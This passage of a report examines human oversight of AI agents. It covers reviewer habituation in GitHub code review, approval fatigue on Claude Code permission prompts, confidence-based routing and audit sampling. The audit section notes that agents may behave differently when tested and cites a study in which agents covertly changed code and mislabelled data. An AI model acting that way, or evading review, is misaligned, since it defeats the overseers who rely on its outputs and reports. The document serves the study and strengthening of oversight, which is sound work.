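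Kaushal and colleagues note that the Digital Services Act requires human involvement in complaint procedures. Under Article 20(6), platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and not solely by automated means. YouTube would have broken this rule if its software had rejected an EU user's appeal with no human involvement. Rejecting a US user's appeal in the same way would not have broken the rule, but it would still have contradicted YouTube's statement that it manually reviews appeals.

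The law requires "supervision", which could mean that a qualified employee watches over a process in which software does most of the work. YouTube promises more on its help page, where it says that a human will review the appeal and evaluate it case by case. A company could therefore comply with a generous reading of the law and still make a false statement to its users.

But a generous reading would make the rule almost useless, because a supervisor who only checks weekly error rates can't help a creator whose appeal the software has just rejected. Requiring meaningful involvement in each decision would better fit the purpose of an appeal.

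EU users can also take a dispute to an independent body. The owner of Chase Car, a channel about electric cars, did so after YouTube closed it for spam. By his account, an automated system first stopped the channel from earning money, a human reviewer then cleared it, and YouTube closed it months later. The dispute body found the closure unjustified, he wrote, but YouTube hadn't acted on the non-binding ruling as of his last update.

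If his account is right, a person did review his channel, but that review protected him only until the next automated check. YouTube could truthfully have told him about the review, but he would also have needed to know whether software could later reverse the reviewer's decision without human approval.

In October 2026, YouTube began testing a 30-day grace period for eligible creators who face termination in some spam cases. They can correct or delete the offending videos, or delete all their videos and keep the channel with its subscribers (Oberoi, 2026, *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank*). But a creator whom the software has wrongly flagged may have to choose between deleting legitimate videos and relying on an appeal, still without knowing whether a person will read it.

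## What carries over to the oversight of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Most of the evidence on how people oversee agents comes from programming, where two kinds of review are common. An agent may ask the user for permission before it runs a command or edits a file. It may also submit finished code as a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before it becomes part of the project.

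In both cases the reviewer has the authority to say no. As in radiology and moderation, whether she catches mistakes depends on her time and attention, but differences in the work affect which findings carry over.

| | Robo-advice | Breast screening | Moderation | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the right answer later known? | Seldom, because markets also affect the result | Often, within a few years | Seldom, unless specialists agree | Sometimes, when a test fails or a bug appears |
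| How long does one output take to check? | Minutes for a plan | About a minute | Seconds to minutes | Seconds for a command, hours for a large change |
| How fast does volume grow? | With the number of clients | With the number of women invited | Fast, with sudden surges | Very fast, because one person can run several agents |
| Are cases independent? | Mostly, though one fault can affect many clients | Mostly, though one fault can affect many scans | Mostly, apart from copies and campaigns | No, because each step builds on earlier ones |
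| Might the model act differently in a test? | No | No | Not the older software | Possibly |

The lack of independence is a problem for any rule that sends only uncertain cases to a person. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the agent has a 99% chance of getting each one right. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, only 37% of such tasks will be error-free, even though no single step looks doubtful enough to send to a person.

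The overseer's position is different too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the person overseeing an agent is usually also its user. She has to judge whether each step is accurate and safe while also trying to get the task finished. They argue that current agents wear down the attention and skill that oversight requires. Much of their evidence comes from older automation, chatbots and programmers' own accounts, but there are now some direct measurements of people reviewing agents' work.

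### 11,429 reviews of agents' code

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers change as they gain experience with agents. The study used about seven months of 2025 records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It followed 400 people who wrote 11,429 reviews in total and had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents such as GitHub Copilot, Devin and OpenAI's Codex.

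A reviewer could approve the code, request changes or only comment. The researchers compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth. Inline comments are notes attached to particular lines of code.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
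| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Between the first and last tenths of each reviewer's record, approval rose by 14.5 percentage points and inline comments fell by 22%. Comparing these two extremes gives the largest difference. Between the first and second halves, approval rose by 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%. The median reviewer had only 17 reviews, fewer than two per tenth, so the figures for the first and last tenths depend heavily on the busiest people. Still, the change was widespread, with 52% of reviewers becoming more approving and 28% becoming less so.

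The median time from when a pull request was opened to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes the wait before anyone opened the code. Yu and colleagues suspect that backlogs were growing and that reviewers spent less time reading.

To check whether reviewers were becoming more lenient in general, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human-written code from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. By June, the approval rate for people's pull requests had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents, so reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone.

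This comparison is weaker than the main one because it doesn't follow individuals. Although 728 people had reviewed both kinds of code, very few had reviewed enough of each in both periods. The mix of work could also have changed. If programmers began giving agents the easy changes and keeping the hard ones, approval would rise for agents' code and fall for people's, even if reviewers were equally careful.

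### Had reviewers learned that the agents were reliable?

A reviewer who has seen an agent write good code many times has reason to trust it more, and the agents may also have improved. The table uses invented numbers for 100 pull requests to show how approval could rise by the same amount for a good reason or a bad one.

| | Early | Later, if the code improved | Later, if reviewers grew careless |
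|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sound changes | 26 | 40 | 26 |
| Faulty changes | 74 | 60 | 74 |
| Sound changes approved | 26 | 40 | 26 |
| Faulty changes approved | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Total approved | 28 | 42 | 42 |
| Faulty share of approved code | 7% | 5% | 38% |

Only the last row separates the two explanations, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. They rely on indirect evidence instead.

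The researchers put most weight on the comments. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote 0.48 fewer inline comments per review, while those with stable approval wrote about as many as before. The researchers argue that a reviewer who had simply learned to trust the agents would approve more code but inspect it just as closely. But the number of comments depends on how many faults a reviewer finds as well as how hard she looks. If the code got better, she would have less to comment on, so the drop fits both learned trust and less careful inspection.

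The timing of approvals is better evidence. If the agents had improved, approval should have risen with the date, even among people new to reviewing agents' code. When Yu and colleagues estimated the effects of experience and date separately, approval rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the date. These effects are hard to separate, though, because every reviewer gains experience as time passes. Programmers may also get better code with experience because they learn which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them.

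Two other checks make it less likely that approval rose because the work became easier or because one agent improved. The median size of agents' pull requests stayed flat. Among people who had reviewed several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Devin and Codex (between 8.7 and 9.8 points). But size is only a rough guide to difficulty, and all the agents received updates that year.

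The evidence leans towards Yu and colleagues' conclusion that reviewers were less careful, but it doesn't rule out justified trust. Both could be true, since a reviewer might be right to read a reliable agent's code less closely and still check it too little.

### Approving an agent's commands

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission prompts according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) and 97% according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026). The company warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

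A high approval rate doesn't prove that users approve commands without checking them, since most commands are safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, so they don't approve everything. But they may reject a plan because they want something different, rather than because they caught a mistake.

To measure attention directly, Anthropic used a version of the planted test case. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Testers knew the study would evaluate them, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. An automated check, in which a second model reviews each action, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

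The human testers added almost nothing to the check, catching six of the 116 dangerous commands it let through. Requiring both the check and a tester to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The relative decline was much steeper than the one breast screening readers showed over a batch. This may be partly because prompts interrupt other work, while reading scans is the radiologist's job. The prevalence effect may also have contributed, because each tester saw only one dangerous command among many safe ones. Some of the decline could also reflect which testers reached the later prompts, since people who click quickly get through more of them.

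The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Real users may be more careful, but they would have to be several times more careful than the testers to match the check. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that it could safely remove the interruptions.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is less reliable. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work.

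Claude Code now uses automated review by default, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. This divides the work of approval, which used to fall to a person. The automated check decides most cases, and the user takes over if it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The deferral rule supports sending people the cases where errors would do the most harm, but only if those people do much better on them than the testers did.

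### Do experienced users oversee less?

In February 2026 Anthropic also published a study of how Claude Code users change with experience. New users let the agent work without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40% of sessions, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work an agent does before it hands control back to the user.

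Experienced users seem to approve fewer actions in advance and intervene when something looks wrong. That can be a better use of attention than clicking through dozens of safe commands. But interruptions would probably have risen even if users' attention hadn't improved, because someone who has turned the prompts off can stop the agent only by interrupting it, while a new user who approves every action can stop it by refusing one.

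Interruptions also don't show whether the user caught an error, because she may just have thought of something to add. Part of the shift towards automatic approval may reflect preference. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of Anthropic's text, notes that the default settings required approval of every action, so some people may have changed them once they knew the product.

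Figures from Anthropic's staff fit the idea of earned trust better. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). If the agent fails less often, people have less to correct. Neither study counts the mistakes that users failed to stop, so neither shows whether experienced users catch a larger or smaller share of the agent's mistakes.

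### Dividing ratings by the AI's confidence

People can do better if they see only the cases where they are likely to help. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on checking whether a model's sentences are true, which is part of overseeing it. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model, each with a verdict from high-quality human raters.

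The AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with that verdict. When confidence was 62% or lower, as it was for 280 sentences (15%), the majority verdict of people recruited online decided.

| Who decides | Correct on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---:|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
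| The AI | 87.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the evidence the AI found | 91.3% |

On the 280 uncertain sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the unaided majority 71.3%. As in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people were more accurate than the AI where it was unsure, though less accurate overall. The DeepMind estimate is probably a little high, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold after seeing which values worked best on the same sentences.

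In a series of experiments, raters' accuracy also depended on which parts of the AI's work they saw. When raters saw its verdict along with its reasoning or confidence, they over-relied on it and did worse than unaided raters on sentences the AI had got wrong. Showing search results and quotations without a verdict raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly and did not lower it on the others.

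The evidence stopped helping as raters gained practice and their unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate on the uncertain sentences. Dividing the sentences still worked, with accuracy reaching 90.3% without any assistance. A team that copies this method should keep testing what its reviewers see, because a display that helps beginners can make more practiced reviewers less accurate.

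Human review took a lot of time even here. In the first experiment, people made about 25 ratings an hour and each sentence had about 5.5 ratings, so the 280 sentences took about 60 hours of work. People got only about 30 more of them right than the AI did. Reviewing an agent's code may take far longer per case, and the code often can't be divided into short statements that a reviewer can check separately.

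### Decisions with no right answer

Jain and colleagues could score every sentence against an accepted verdict. But agents also face choices with several reasonable answers, which a reviewer can't settle by checking the facts. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They made five decisions, such as whether to measure the harvest per hectare or per unit of cost. For each decision, the researchers secretly tossed a coin to choose which of two defensible options the agent would favour.

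The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, the figure would have been about 50%, whatever the analysts preferred. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) reports that more than three quarters of them repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, but only 15% mentioned the AI. In a later survey, about half of respondents considered the final recommendation more their own idea than the AI's.

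Neither option was wrong, so this isn't over-reliance in the strict sense. The analysts may also have thought such close choices weren't worth much effort. But the agent's random preference settled most of the choices, even though each analyst had the authority, information and skill to decide differently. For decisions like these, a person could write down her own preference before seeing the agent's, as a radiologist can before seeing the software's marks.

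### When the work takes a day to do

The amount of work in a single output has grown quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 this was about one hour. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

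Checking a task usually takes less time than doing it. If checking takes a tenth of the time, reviewing a 27-hour task would take 2.7 hours, about as long as a radiologist needs to read 200 mammograms at 50 seconds each. If the trend continued for another year, tasks would be about ten times longer, and checking one would take about 27 hours. Automatic tests could shorten the checking a great deal, but someone has to make sure the tests cover what matters.

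The 27-hour figure is less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same margin applied to the newer tasks, the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

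By definition, an agent fails half the tasks that are as long as its time horizon, so people can't simply leave such tasks to it, even when the horizon is long. METR (2026) warns that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. It also expects that when an agent needs half as many interventions, each may take more human labour because the failures are more complex. When interventions among Anthropic's staff dropped from 5.4 to 3.3, the time spent on them might therefore have fallen by a smaller proportion.

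Volume is growing along with length. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Some employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic is an unusually heavy user of its own product, so most companies are probably some way behind. But the share of GitHub projects that use coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, according to Anthropic.

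Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points to another finding from that study, that agents spend more time waiting for people than working. He notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. This matters for oversight because a manager who treats waiting agents as waste will push reviewers to work at full capacity and rush their reviews, even though letting agents wait may do less harm than approving bad work.

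### What an audit sample can show

A radiology program gives an image the same score whether or not anyone is testing the program, so a hospital can learn a lot from trying it on old scans. An AI agent may be able to tell a test from real work, so its behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of what it will do in use. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues saw agents covertly change code and mislabel data in simulated workplaces, so some of an agent's errors might be deliberate.

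An audit sample avoids part of this problem if the team chooses the cases at random after the agent has finished ordinary work. The choice can't affect finished work, so the sampled tasks should resemble the others. This is a good reason to prefer audits of real work over test results. But if the agent could tell in advance which tasks the team would audit, the sample would no longer represent the rest.

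Auditors also have to recognise the faults. If they examine 200 finished tasks and find nothing serious, the true rate of serious faults is probably below 1.5%, assuming they recognise every one. It could be as high as 3% if they recognise only half. In breast screening, a missed cancer usually shows up later, so the estimate can be corrected, but a well-hidden fault in code may never surface. An audit of agents' work therefore sets a minimum for the error rate more reliably than a maximum.

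Auditing long tasks also takes much longer than auditing permission requests. At 2.7 hours each, 200 tasks would take one person 540 hours, or more than three months of work.

### Detecting weaker review

Approval rates can rise for good reasons, so a team needs other signs that its reviewers are becoming careless. One sign is how long reviews take relative to the complexity of the changes. A team could set a benchmark time for each level of complexity and look for reviewers whose times fall well below it. If someone's average drops from 20 minutes to five while the changes stay just as complex, another reviewer should recheck some of the code that person approved.

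Review time has to be measured as active reading time, because turnaround time rose in the GitHub study while effort may have fallen. Complexity is harder to measure, since ten lines that control who can log in may need more thought than 500 lines of routine text. People also get faster as they learn a project, so a short review is a reason to check the reviewer's work but doesn't prove it was bad.

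Yu and colleagues propose flagging long runs of approvals by one person for a second look. This makes sense for pull requests, where the approval rate is 42%. If each decision were independent, a run of ten approvals would start by chance only about once in 6,000 times. But users approve 97% of permission prompts, so more than half of all sequences of 20 would contain no refusal, and the rule would flag runs constantly.

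They also suggest showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed, alongside the defects later found in the code they approved. This would be the most useful of their proposals, because the defects show whether reviewers' trust was justified or careless. But defects may take months to appear, and some never will.

Another proposal, which Mitchell and colleagues also make, is to rotate reviewers so that nobody spends too long on agents' work. If repeated exposure makes people careless, shorter stints should help. But rotation also removes reviewers who have learned an agent's typical mistakes, and after a year everyone on the team may have had the same exposure. Neither paper tests whether attention recovers after a break.

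Planting faults would show how well reviewers catch problems sooner than counting defects would, and more clearly than timing reviews. A team could mix 50 faulty changes into its normal queue over several months and count how many its reviewers caught. If they caught 60%, their true catch rate would probably be within about 14 percentage points of that. The team would have to keep the planted changes out of the finished product. It would also have to vary the faults, because reviewers who spot a broken calculation may still miss a change that does something nobody asked for.
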